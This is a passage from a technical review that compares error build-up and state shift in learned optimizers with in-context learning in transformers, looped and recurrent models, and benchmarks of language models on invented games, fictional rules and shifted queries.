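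Ghosh and colleagues' results on artificial languages are harder to explain as retrieval, because many models learned to tell grammatical strings from corrupted ones. But how well the models learned in context depended on which tokens served as the alphabet, while fine-tuning worked about equally well with any alphabet. A procedure that learned only from the patterns in the prompt would not depend on the choice of symbols, so even here pretraining affected what the models could learn.

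## Do errors build up over a context as they do over a training run?

A learned optimizer runs for thousands of steps, and each step starts from the weights produced by the last one. A fault too small to matter in a short run can therefore ruin a long one, which may be part of why VeLO became unreliable past 200,000 steps. A language model also performs many computations on a long prompt, but whether errors build up depends on how much each computation uses the result of the previous one, which varies a lot between architectures.

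### How an error travels through a training run

Huang and colleagues, who developed a meta-training method called ELO (efficient long-horizon learning), describe the build-up with a short formula:

$$\text{gap}_m \;\approx\; C_{0,m}\,\epsilon_0 + C_{1,m}\,\epsilon_1 + \dots + C_{m-1,m}\,\epsilon_{m-1}$$

Here $\text{gap}_m$ is the difference between the weights at step $m$ and those of an ideal run, $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the update at step $n$, and $C_{n,m}$ is the effect that this error still has at step $m$. The formula holds for any optimizer and leaves $C_{n,m}$ open. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, it is a product with one factor for each step in between:

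$$C_{n,m} = \prod_{j=n+1}^{m-1} \big(I - \alpha H^{(j)}\big)$$

where $H^{(j)}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures at step $j$. With a single weight, this is the factor $1 - \alpha h$ from the step-size example. Suppose that an optimizer makes a fresh error of size 1 at every step:

| Factor per step | Total error after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
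| 1.01 | 170 | 2.1 million |

The three cases are still fairly close after 100 steps, so short meta-training runs barely penalize the last one, as in the example from STAR's stability analysis.

The same product makes it hard to meta-train on long runs. In 2019, Metz and colleagues worked out how the loss after $T$ steps of gradient descent depends on a learned learning rate:

$$\frac{dL(\theta_T)}{d\alpha} = -\Big\langle g^{(T)},\; \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Big( \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} \big(I - \alpha H^{(j)}\big) \Big)\, g^{(i)} \Big\rangle$$

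where $g^{(i)}$ is the gradient at step $i$. Each term follows a small change in the learning rate from step $i$ to the end of the run. If the factors are larger than 1 in some direction, the terms from early steps grow exponentially and swamp the rest. The training signal is therefore least usable in the runs where errors grow fastest.

Hand-designed optimizers have this problem too. Metz and colleagues trained a small two-layer network with Adam for 40 steps, using 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and the same random numbers each time. The runs started out together but ended with drastically different networks. When such small changes have such large effects, the outer gradient at one setting is a poor guide even to neighboring settings.

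A common way around the explosion is to cut each run into windows and backpropagate only within each window, but this introduces a bias. Metz and colleagues used this method to meta-train Adam's learning rate, starting from 0.001, which is close to the best value. Meta-training with short windows lowered the rate and made the results worse, while windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised it and improved them. The outer gradient pushes the rate up strongly early in a run and down weakly later. Short windows presumably miss much of the early push because the benefit of a large early step comes after the window ends.

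Their own solution was to average the outer loss over small random changes to the optimizer's weights, which smooths out the abrupt jumps. They estimated the gradient of this average by both backpropagation and evolution strategies, and gave more weight to the less noisy estimate. The noise in the two could differ by 20 orders of magnitude. This method let them meta-train on runs of 10,000 steps.

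### Restarting from late in the run

Even when the gradient estimate is good, most meta-training covers the early steps of runs. A common recipe starts every run from random weights and samples its length from between 100 and 2,000 steps, with half the runs shorter than about 450. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well.

ELO saves the state with the lowest loss from each run, the point after which the loss stalled or diverged. The next run resumes from that state with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. Several runs in a row can resume this way, so meta-training gets much further than 2,000 steps. When Huang and colleagues varied the probability of resuming, the latest step reached was 5,153 at 0.1 and 91,221 at 0.9.

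Used alone, frequent restarts backfired. An optimizer that had not yet learned reliable updates met its own worst states, the outer gradients became large and noisy, and the result transferred poorly. Huang and colleagues therefore added guidance from a known optimizer, which they call the expert. At each step they compute both updates and continue from a mixture of the results:

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-a)\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{expert}} + a\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{learned}}$$

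As the share $a$ rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, the objective shifts from imitating the expert to lowering the loss. By the end the expert has no influence, so the learned optimizer can surpass it.

They applied ELO to Celo2, using Muon as the expert, and to a simpler per-weight network with 32 units per layer, using Adam as the expert. Meta-training used four tiny image tasks and took less than seven GPU-hours. The table gives the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers after 50,000 steps.

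| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Per-weight network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Per-weight network with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than AdamW, Muon or plain Celo2 on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, it still beat AdamW and plain Celo2, but Muon did best.

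Part of this improvement comes from guidance, which helped the per-weight network a great deal even without restarts. Adding restarts helped further, by a margin that grew towards the end of the run, as one would expect if meta-training had lacked late states. The best restart frequency was 0.1 for a 10,000-step image task and 0.8 for the 124-million-weight language model. Celo2 gained much less than the per-weight network, probably because its normalized updates and user-chosen step size had already removed most of the problem.

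### A fixed number of layers

An ordinary transformer has no comparable chain of steps. Each layer reads only the output of the layer below it, at the current and earlier positions, so the longest chain of computations has one step per layer, however many examples the prompt holds. Regression prompts also supply the true output for every example, so a wrong prediction for one example does not affect the next. But when a model writes text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, and an early mistake can influence everything that follows.

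If each layer of a 12-layer transformer repeated the fixed gradient step from the earlier example on doubled inputs, the error would grow by a factor of $3^{12}$, or about 531,000. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer stayed fairly accurate on doubled inputs, so its layers cannot be repeating that step.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked at what the layers do instead. They trained transformers on regression prompts, then fitted a separate output layer to each layer's activations to get a prediction from every depth. They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with an iterative form of Newton's method, which approaches the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ by repeating

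$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

With a single input dimension, the share of the answer still missing is $r_k = 1 - S M_k$, and each iteration squares it. If half is missing at first, a quarter is missing after one iteration, a sixteenth after two and 1/256 after three. Gradient descent only multiplies the missing share by a fixed factor at each step.

The transformer's predictions improved at the rate of Newton's method from about the third layer to the eighth, with each middle layer making as much progress as roughly three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformer also worked on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, which greatly slow gradient descent.

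Squaring increases the missing share if its absolute value starts above 1. The textbook method prevents this by scaling its first guess to the current inputs. If a network instead learned a constant scale, and its first guess left half the answer missing on training prompts, doubling the inputs would make the missing share start at −7, then go to 49 and 2,401. Garg and colleagues' result rules this out as well, so if their transformer runs Newton's method, it must adjust its first guess to some extent.

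Similar predictions do not prove that the layers run Newton's method, though. Each layer has its own weights, so a fault in one won't necessarily recur in the next. Fu and colleagues also found that the last few layers made slower progress. They suggest that the error was already so small by then that a precise procedure would have lowered the training loss very little.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* reports the same levelling-off in much deeper models. On problems with five unknowns, the mean squared error stalled at around $10^{-8}$, and going from 32 layers to 64 made very little difference. Gradient descent reaches an error about a million times lower. This is partly because softmax attention cannot multiply two numbers exactly. However, each transformer ran at the depth it was trained at, so these results show how precise it gets at that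 depth, but not what happens when it runs with more layers.

An experiment in the same paper comes closer to a learned optimizer. Small three-layer models learned to compute a single gradient, with an error of about $10^{-13}$ on the training problems, and then supplied the gradient at every step of ordinary gradient descent. A model built from gated convolutions reached very precise solutions this way and stayed fairly accurate on unfamiliar outputs. One built from linear attention did much worse on unfamiliar outputs, and its repeated steps eventually diverged, even though both architectures can represent the gradient exactly.

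### Running one layer for longer

A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can run for more loops than it was trained with. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained one on the same 20-dimensional regression prompts as Garg and colleagues. With a single looped layer, it matched a 12-layer transformer with twelve times as many weights. After training with 30 loops, its answer settled and stayed stable when they ran it for more loops.

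This stability depended on two choices. The first was to add the prompt $P$ back in at every loop, so that the state $Y_t$ changes by

$$Y_{t+1} = M(Y_t + P)$$

Without this, the error rose quickly once the model ran past the number of loops it was trained with. The second choice was to train with enough loops, because a model trained with too few could also diverge past that number. Yang and colleagues tried between 12 and 50 loops and settled on 20 for linear regression.

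Their training loss may have helped, because it averaged the error over the last several loops. To do well on it, a model has to reach the answer early and then keep it. That favours a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. For a fixed point to be stable, each loop has to shrink small errors in every direction, which is the same condition STAR's analysis gives for stable training. VeLO's meta-training scored only the final loss, which did not reward staying at a good solution in the same way.

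A task with a clear final answer can still go wrong, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, show for graph connectivity. Given the links between some points, the model has to decide which points are connected by any path. They analyze a simplified attention layer in which each loop triples the distance that information travels. If the training graphs need more than $K$ loops, a layer trained at $K$ loops cannot finish the job. It hedges by blending its answer slightly towards a uniform guess. After $t$ loops, the part of the answer that depends on the graph carries the factor

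$$\gamma^{(3^t - 1)/2}$$

with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Suppose that the layer trained with three loops and keeps 99% of this part at that depth. It then keeps 75% after six loops, 43% after seven and 8% after eight.

More loops therefore help only within a limited range. In one experiment, a layer trained with three loops on chains of four points exactly solved chains of 16 points when it ran for six loops. It missed connections when it ran for fewer loops and predicted connections that didn't exist when it ran for more. Training with more loops widened the range. This result is the closest theoretical match to the long-run failures of learned optimizers. The hedge adds almost no error at the training length, but its effect compounds beyond that length.

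Evidence from larger models is mixed. *dLoop* (2026) describes a looped language model trained with up to three extra loops. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 78.1% with four extra loops and 78.4% with five, about the same as with three. But going two loops past the training limit is a mild test. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a looped language model called Huginn performs as well or better beyond its trained depth, but models whose internal processing drifts from loop to loop tend to get worse.

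Luck in training also matters. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares repeated training runs on binary addition. Some of the looped models worked on inputs far longer than those in training, while others collapsed soon after the training length. The standard deviation of their accuracy on long inputs was about 0.09 or 0.12, depending on the set-up. For ordinary transformers, whose accuracy reliably fell on long inputs, it was less than 0.01. Good performance at the training length evidently did not determine whether a looped model would work on longer inputs.

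*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a looped model can run indefinitely only if it has fixed points that attract nearby states and depend on the input. Such fixed points suit problems like sudoku, but *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that they are the wrong goal when the state has to keep changing, as when simulating a grid of cells that update by a rule. An optimizer in the middle of a run similarly has to keep making progress without drifting off course.

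### Prompts longer than those in training

Adding examples to a prompt does not add layers, so an ordinary transformer can fail on long prompts without errors compounding. The length limit in language model training is set in tokens rather than examples, and most tests of length also use tokens.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports on models with 345 million weights that were trained on contexts of 8,000 tokens and then tested on finding items hidden in longer texts. Several models shared one attention architecture and differed only in how they encoded each token's position. With rotary encoding, which is common in language models, retrieval failed at 16,000 tokens, the first length tested beyond the training length. With no position encoding, retrieval got much worse by 32,000 tokens. With the encoding from an older model called T5, the model could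 still find a single item at 512,000 tokens, though it got worse at harder tasks such as tracking the values of variables.

Changing only the position encoding thus moved the failure from 16,000 tokens to beyond 512,000 on the simplest task. This looks like the problem with VeLO's clock, where one input went outside its usual range, not like an accumulation of errors. Changing the attention architecture while keeping the encoding fixed made a similarly large difference, so position is not the whole explanation. Finding a hidden item is also a different skill from combining hundreds of examples into one estimate.

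### Layers that optimize as they read

Some newer language models contain layers that are much more like learned optimizers. Such a layer stores what it has read in a matrix $\Phi$ and updates the matrix at every token. Each token supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the matrix should return the value when given the key. DeltaNet, one of the best-known designs, uses the rule

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

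This is one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - \Phi k_t \rVert^2$. The curvature of that error is $k_t k_t^\top$ and the learning rate is $\beta_t$, so the bracket has the same form, $I - \alpha H$, as in a training run. The run is as long as the text, but in the usual design the keys have length 1 and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so existing errors can persist but the bracket never makes them larger.

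The mesa layer, named after mesa-optimization, does away with small steps. At every token it computes the matrix that best fits everything read so far:

$$\Phi_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}$$

This is ridge regression with a penalty $\Lambda$ on large values. $G_t$ is a sum of the products $v_i k_i^\top$ over all tokens so far, with gradually less weight on older tokens, and $H_t$ is the same weighted sum of the products $k_i k_i^\top$. An iterative solver does the division, normally in 30 steps. Only the sums $G_t$ and $H_t$ carry over to the next token, so an inaccurate solution at one token is not the starting point for the next.

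von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, trained language models with a billion weights on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on up to 32,000. They used the same architecture throughout and swapped only the layer that combines information across tokens. DeltaNet and the standard transformer failed catastrophically on the longer texts. MesaNet held up better than most other recurrent models and about as well as Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with a discount on older content. Since DeltaNet's update cannot enlarge errors, and discounting old content seems to have prevented the failure, the trouble was probably a build-up of old material in the matrix.

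A model could score well on this test while ignoring distant text, since a transformer that could attend only to the last 1,024 tokens did about as well as MesaNet, and on some texts better. The results on MesaNet's solver are more informative. In some parts of the network, the regression problem became harder to solve as the text grew. When von Oswald and colleagues cut the number of solver steps everywhere, predictions late in the text worsened most. When they let the solver stop once its error was small enough, the model did as well as before with about nine steps on average. A fixed number of layers does not provide such a check on error.

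Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, tested the cause of failures on long texts directly. They studied Mamba-2 and similar models, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token and start each text with a state of zeros. They suspected that the models fail because long texts lead to states that never occurred in training. To test this, they briefly continued the training of three Mamba-2 models from different starting states:

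| Starting state | Effect on texts longer than in training |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the smallest model, none in the others |
| Noise with the average and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, not in the largest |
| The actual final state from another text | All three models worked on 32,000 tokens |

The last method took only 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training. With 500 steps, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens worked on sequences of 128,000. The repaired models had larger states than the originals at almost every position, so the size of the state was not the problem. The repaired models worked because they had trained on states of that kind.

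This remedy is nearly the same as ELO's, which also restarts from states that the procedure itself produced late in a run. Something like meta-overfitting also occurred in a Mamba-2 model with 85 million weights, which failed on long texts only after it had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size. In both kinds of system, a large part of the failure on long runs seems to come from unfamiliar states.

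The other half of the optimizer's problem, the faulty training signal, also has an equivalent. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) starts from the fact that the gradient of a later loss with respect to an earlier state is again a product with one factor per step. In one task, the model reads a list of pairs and later must recall each item's partner. It got 96.3% right with the full gradient, but 0.6% when Jiang cut the gradient at fixed boundaries, as in truncated meta-training. In another task, where the model applies the same fixed rule at every token, the gradient depended very little on anything that crossed the boundaries. Truncation thus does the most harm when an early computation, such as storing an example, is useful only later.

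Jiang's remedy rescales the signal as it travels backwards, keeping its size steady without changing its direction at the point of correction. In one test task, a simple case of in-context learning, the model must follow the rules of a small machine given in the prompt. On texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, up to 128 times the training length, accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary training. The remedy also improved the predictions of language models trained on 4,000-token texts at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens.

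### When more inner steps make things worse

Test-time training layers replace the matrix with a small neural network and train it by gradient descent while the model reads. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) increased the number of gradient steps without retraining the model. The inner loss fell, as expected, but performance on the model's actual task got steadily worse.

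A second experiment makes it doubtful that this is the horizon failure of a learned optimizer, despite the resemblance. Liu and colleagues retrained the model with the sign of every inner gradient reversed, so that each step raised the inner loss. The language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, so the layer cannot depend on minimizing its inner loss. They prove that the layer amounts to a form of linear attention, in which the surrounding weights can compensate for a change of sign. Extra steps probably do harm because the rest of the network has adapted to a certain number of them.

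Long inner runs are not harmful in themselves. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps training as it reads, by predicting the next word of the text. Meta-learning prepares its starting weights for this training. The model kept the same lead over full attention as contexts grew to 128,000 tokens.

*Titans* (2025) also trains a memory network at test time. In its hardest retrieval test, an earlier test-time training layer's score fell from 79% at 2,000 tokens to zero at 16,000, while the Titans memory module's score fell only from 90% to 81%. A later reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025), found that updating only the memory, with the rest of the network frozen, was not enough for meaningful learning at test time.

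In most of these layers, people wrote the update rule and training shaped only its inputs. HOPE, introduced in *Nested Learning* (2025), also learns the update algorithm itself, which makes it the nearest thing to a learned optimizer inside a language model. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies HOPE's self-modifying part to images. There, the update was unstable without constraints, and controlling the step size fixed this. STAR's designers had also found that a learned update must be limited in size to remain stable.

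### Telling compounding from unfamiliar states

Unfamiliar states and compounding errors can both make long runs fail, and a rising error curve does not distinguish them. A better test is to estimate $C_{n,m}$ directly by changing a single example early in a long prompt, or slightly nudging a recurrent layer's state, and measuring how much the predictions differ at increasing distances from the change. If the difference grows, errors are compounding. If it shrinks or stays level while accuracy gets worse, unfamiliar states or positions are more likely the cause. The same test would work on a learned optimizer, but it should compare losses rather than weights, because even two nearly identical runs with Adam can produce very different networks.

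Regression prompts would suit this experiment because least squares gives the right answer for any number of examples. A model trained on prompts of 40 examples could be given 400 or 4,000, while a control gets only the last 40. If the control did better, the older examples would be making the predictions worse. Repeating the test with several position encodings would show how much of the harm comes from position alone. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of a small perturbation should not keep growing with distance, because the number of layers limits how many times it can be passed on. Sustained growth is most likely in a layer that learns its own update rule and has no limit on its step size.

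## Does in-context learning in large language models break under shift?

Most of the evidence on in-context learning so far comes from small transformers trained on tasks that an experimenter chose. Researchers have also tested large language models on invented games, fictional laws, constructed languages and strings of symbols. These tests bear more directly on the four views but are harder to interpret, because nobody can list a language model's training tasks to confirm that a new task differs from them.

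### What is outside the training data?

One way to check whether a task is new to a model is to search its training text, but few developers publish theirs. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested translation between English and 21 constructed languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. They also wanted to estimate how much of each language was in a model's training text, but could do so only for OLMo-2, the latest open model they knew of with a searchable training corpus. For each language, they searched the corpus for up to 10,000 eight-token sequences and averaged the number of matches. This search finds only exact copies and can miss a grammar guide that uses other sentences, so a count of zero would not prove that the language was new to the model.

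A model may also have seen the test material before. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes experiments with invented, language-like rules. During the pilot study, ChatGPT appeared to recall parts of the project from weeks earlier, including fragments of at least one rule. Ruling out earlier exposure would require a local model, perhaps one built for the purpose, but the experiments need models near the frontier, which outsiders cannot inspect.

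The problem is worse with well-known datasets. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites an analysis by Bordt and colleagues of language models that predict table entries from a few examples. Some of the strong results could equally well come from memorized benchmarks.

Another approach is to write new tasks and confirm that models can't do them without the source material in the prompt. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts invent material such as the legal system of a fictional country, alter real facts, or pick very obscure documents. Without this material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the answers were not stored in its weights.

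This still does not make the tasks a shift for an inner learning algorithm. The model has read many real legal codes and judgments that apply them, so a fictional code may be no more of a shift than a new $w$ drawn from the training distribution. Because there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two text tasks are, the most informative experiments compare the same model's results when only one thing changes.

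### Invented games

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 20 new text games with hidden rules, many of them counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Each model played each game for five or ten rounds and had to work out the rules from the results. The gain in the table is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three.

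| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |

The top human reached a higher peak than any model, but Li and colleagues chose that player because of that peak. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better on the average round.

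These models played through a coding tool that let them run calculations and check plans. To isolate what they learned from the prompt, a second comparison had each model play either with no record of earlier rounds or with the complete record in its prompt. Kimi K3's gain was 0.3 without the record and 16.9 with it, and Claude Opus 5's was −5.1 without it and 11.4 with it. The weights and the games were the same in both conditions, so this improvement is in-context learning. The designers had made up the rules the models learned, and some deliberately contradicted common knowledge.

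Models tended to learn more slowly in the half of the games where the characters, objects or layout changed between rounds while the underlying rule stayed the same. The slowdown tended to be larger for weaker models. The closest comparison for a learned optimizer is an unfamiliar kind of task, like VeLO's graph network or reinforcement learning runs. The language models slowed somewhat, but none of their results resemble a run that diverges.

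Some of the low scores have little to do with learning. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, and left a later guest with nowhere to stay. In a game about making gems, agents kept repeating a recipe that partly worked and stopped testing others. A player chooses which experiments to run, and a bad choice leaves even a good learner with poor data. Small regression transformers never face this problem because the experimenter supplies the examples.

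*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separates finding a game's rules from using them. Its 70 games consist of short strings of characters, with hidden rules and goals. Opus 5 won 50 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and goal, with no advice on strategy, and it won 69.

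So Gemini could apply almost any of these unfamiliar rules once somebody had stated them in words, but it had difficulty inferring them. Long context may also have contributed, because Gemini experimented most when it lacked the rules, and Battleday and colleagues had the impression that it got worse as the record of play grew. Leaked solutions probably did not affect the results much, since Gemini won about as often on the published games as on the private ones. At least one person solved each game at the first attempt, which is a much lower bar than one person solving all 70.

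Model rankings can also hold on new games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranks models on 50 generated betting games. Predictions from those results had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the models' strength on ten fresh games from the same generator. On ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. By contrast, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found that rankings on familiar regression prompts did not predict rankings on shifted ones. But *GENSTRAT*'s fresh generated games may be only a small shift from the original 50, and a ranking can stay the same while every model plays worse.

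### New rules in long documents

CL-bench has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents. In one task, the model reads the manual for a fleet of delivery drones and has to write a valid set of commands for a dangerous cargo. An answer counts only if it satisfies every item on an expert's checklist. Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

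Scores this low look like a collapse on unfamiliar material, but the scoring rule accounts for much of it. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, re-analyzed the benchmark and found that GPT-5.1 satisfied 76% of the individual checklist items. A task has about 17 items on average. If a model satisfied each one independently with probability $p$, it would solve such a task with probability

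$$p^{17}$$

which is 42% for $p = 0.95$ and only 1% for $p = 0.76$. GPT-5.1 did much better than 1% because its errors were concentrated in some of the tasks.

Zhong and colleagues looked at the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single item. About three quarters of the missed items concerned a local rule about form or procedure, such as an exact warning label that a log entry must contain. The documents nearly always state or demonstrate these rules, but a reader could infer only 23% of them from the user's question. Each of twelve existing methods, most for retrieving relevant passages or checking answers, raised the score by less than one percentage point or lowered it.

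The models did better when they first listed the local rules, then answered, checked the answer against the list and repaired it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, rose from 14.1% to 19.4%. Lists from other tasks made the results worse than having no list. Overlooked instructions therefore explain part of the failure, but GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks even with the lists.

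CL-bench's fourth category, in which models must find laws in experimental data or work within a simulated environment, is the closest to what a learned optimizer does. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of these tasks, compared with 23.7% to 25.3% in each of the other categories, where the documents state the rules. This fits the result from DiG-bench. But the fourth category also has the longest inputs, averaging about 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the others. Dou and colleagues found that models did worse as inputs got longer, so length could explain some or all of the difference.

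Unfamiliar content may not be the main difficulty. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses group chats, personal archives and other records of everyday life instead of fictional rule systems. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks, and the average was 13.8%. On *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds images, the best of six models scored 0.28. If models do this badly with ordinary material, their scores on CL-bench are weak evidence that in-context learning fails under shift. A better test would pair each fictional legal code with a real one of the same length and complexity.

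### Constructed languages and large numbers

Some of the languages Jeong and colleagues tested borrow their words from existing languages, as Interlingua does from English and the Romance languages, while others, such as Kotava, have invented vocabularies. On a measure of overlap with the correct translation, open models averaged 35.2 when translating languages with borrowed words into English, but only 14.5 for those with invented words. Models scored better on languages that appeared more in their training text, but only among the languages with borrowed words.

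They then put the closest dictionary entry for each word into the prompt:

| Model | Gain, invented words | Gain, borrowed words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The models gained most from the prompt where they had the least knowledge of their own, but the extra gain is small compared with an average gap of about 21 points. Some entries were probably wrong, because Jeong and colleagues chose them by similarity of spelling. Translation with a word list also depends more on looking up words than on inferring a rule, so this result has little bearing on the comparison with learned optimizers.

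Input scale is a much closer match, since it caused trouble for both learned optimizers and small regression transformers. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model received a function's values at small inputs and had to predict its values at much larger ones. It broadly continued the trend for straight lines and correctly predicted values near zero for three bell-shaped curves. By contrast, small transformers' predictions levelled off in the tests by Naim and colleagues.

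One likely reason for the difference is that a language model writes a number digit by digit. In a transformer whose output layer produces the number directly, a limit on the size of the activations also limits the size of the number, but a language model can write a large number without large activations. However, the test is small and uses very common functions, so a model that only recognized a line or a bell curve would also pass. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers trained on several kinds of function tend to apply whichever kind gives a low error on the new prompt.

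### Queries unlike the examples

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the largest controlled study of shift within a prompt. It tests GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, including judging whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. De Wynter used artificial symbols and generated the strings with small random processes to keep the models from relying on what they already knew. The main results are based on 1.89 million predictions per model.

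A prompt held up to 100 examples from one setting of the random process. The queries came from five test sets, one with the same setting and four with increasingly different ones. For each type of prompt, de Wynter fitted a line to the accuracies on the five sets. The slopes appear to be percentage points per set, which gives these approximate losses between the first set and the last:

| Prompt | Slope | Approximate total loss |
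|---|---|---|
| Examples only | −0.4 | 2 points |
| Examples and a task description | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Examples and an automatically improved description | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Examples worked through in steps (chain of thought) | −1.4 | 6 points |

GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting had the steepest slope, −2.7, a total drop of about 11 points. Yet chain of thought was also the best prompt on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter infers that it helps a model adapt to the examples but also ties the model more closely to them.

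More examples raised accuracy with every type of prompt, and the best averages mostly came with 50 or 100, but the added examples did not protect against the shift. They did make the wording of the prompt matter less. When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, the models did very badly with few examples, but with enough examples they came close to their best results with normal prompts on seven of the nine tasks. Unclear instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the losses under shift.

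De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. The average losses in accuracy are small compared with the thousandfold rise in relative error that Naim and colleagues found in small transformers. But these averages probably understate the damage, because accuracy cannot fall much on tasks a model has not learned. Average accuracy was only around 50%, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

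This is also probably not the kind of shift that breaks learned optimizers. The shift is between the examples and the query, not between the training tasks and the task in the prompt. For VeLO, the equivalent would be to train a classifier on one set of photographs and test it on a different set. If the classifier did badly, few people would blame the optimizer. De Wynter's results for ordinary methods, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, are a useful control. These methods also got worse on the shifted queries in every task where they were tried, except the one about even numbers of zeros.

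Length is a further complication, because the shifted queries were longer in most of the tasks. In the reversal task, which had the largest loss, the strings grew from 86 characters on average to 567. In the even-zeros task, they stayed at 17 or 18.

The models also failed some tasks without any shift. Their best average was 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string but 63% on checking a path through a maze, although a very simple kind of machine can do both. They never averaged more than 16% on adding up the balance of a vending machine, however many examples they were given. De Wynter tested only single calls to models without built-in reasoning, and expects reasoning models to do better but still be brittle. Current models could also write a short program for any of these tasks.

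### Reversed labels

An older line of work changes the labels instead of the inputs. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class with the labels swapped, so that positive film reviews were labelled negative and negative ones positive. They scored the answers against the true labels, which means a model that followed the examples would score well below 50% accuracy.

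Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of one large model, an early version of InstructGPT, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. As in Pan and colleagues' tests, large models also handled arbitrary labels, here words such as "foo" and "bar", much better than small ones did. These results count against the idea that language models can only retrieve familiar tasks, at least for simple changes to the labels.

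Instruction tuning (extra training on tasks phrased as instructions) had mixed effects. When labels in the prompt were reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models against the true labels fell as low as 31%, which means they often followed the reversed ones. The instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. But tuning improved performance with arbitrary labels, by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model. The tuning data used natural labels with their normal meanings, so relying more on those meanings would have helped during tuning. This looks somewhat like meta-overfitting in learned optimizers, although an optimizer's weights hold no knowledge of what the labels mean.

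*Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Shi et al., 2024) explains the effect of size with two solvable models, one for linear regression and one for a parity task. In both, the best small transformer uses only the most important hidden features, while a larger one also uses less important ones. The larger transformer therefore picks up more of the prompt, including its noise. On this account, larger models can follow reversed labels and are sensitive to wrong ones for the same reason.

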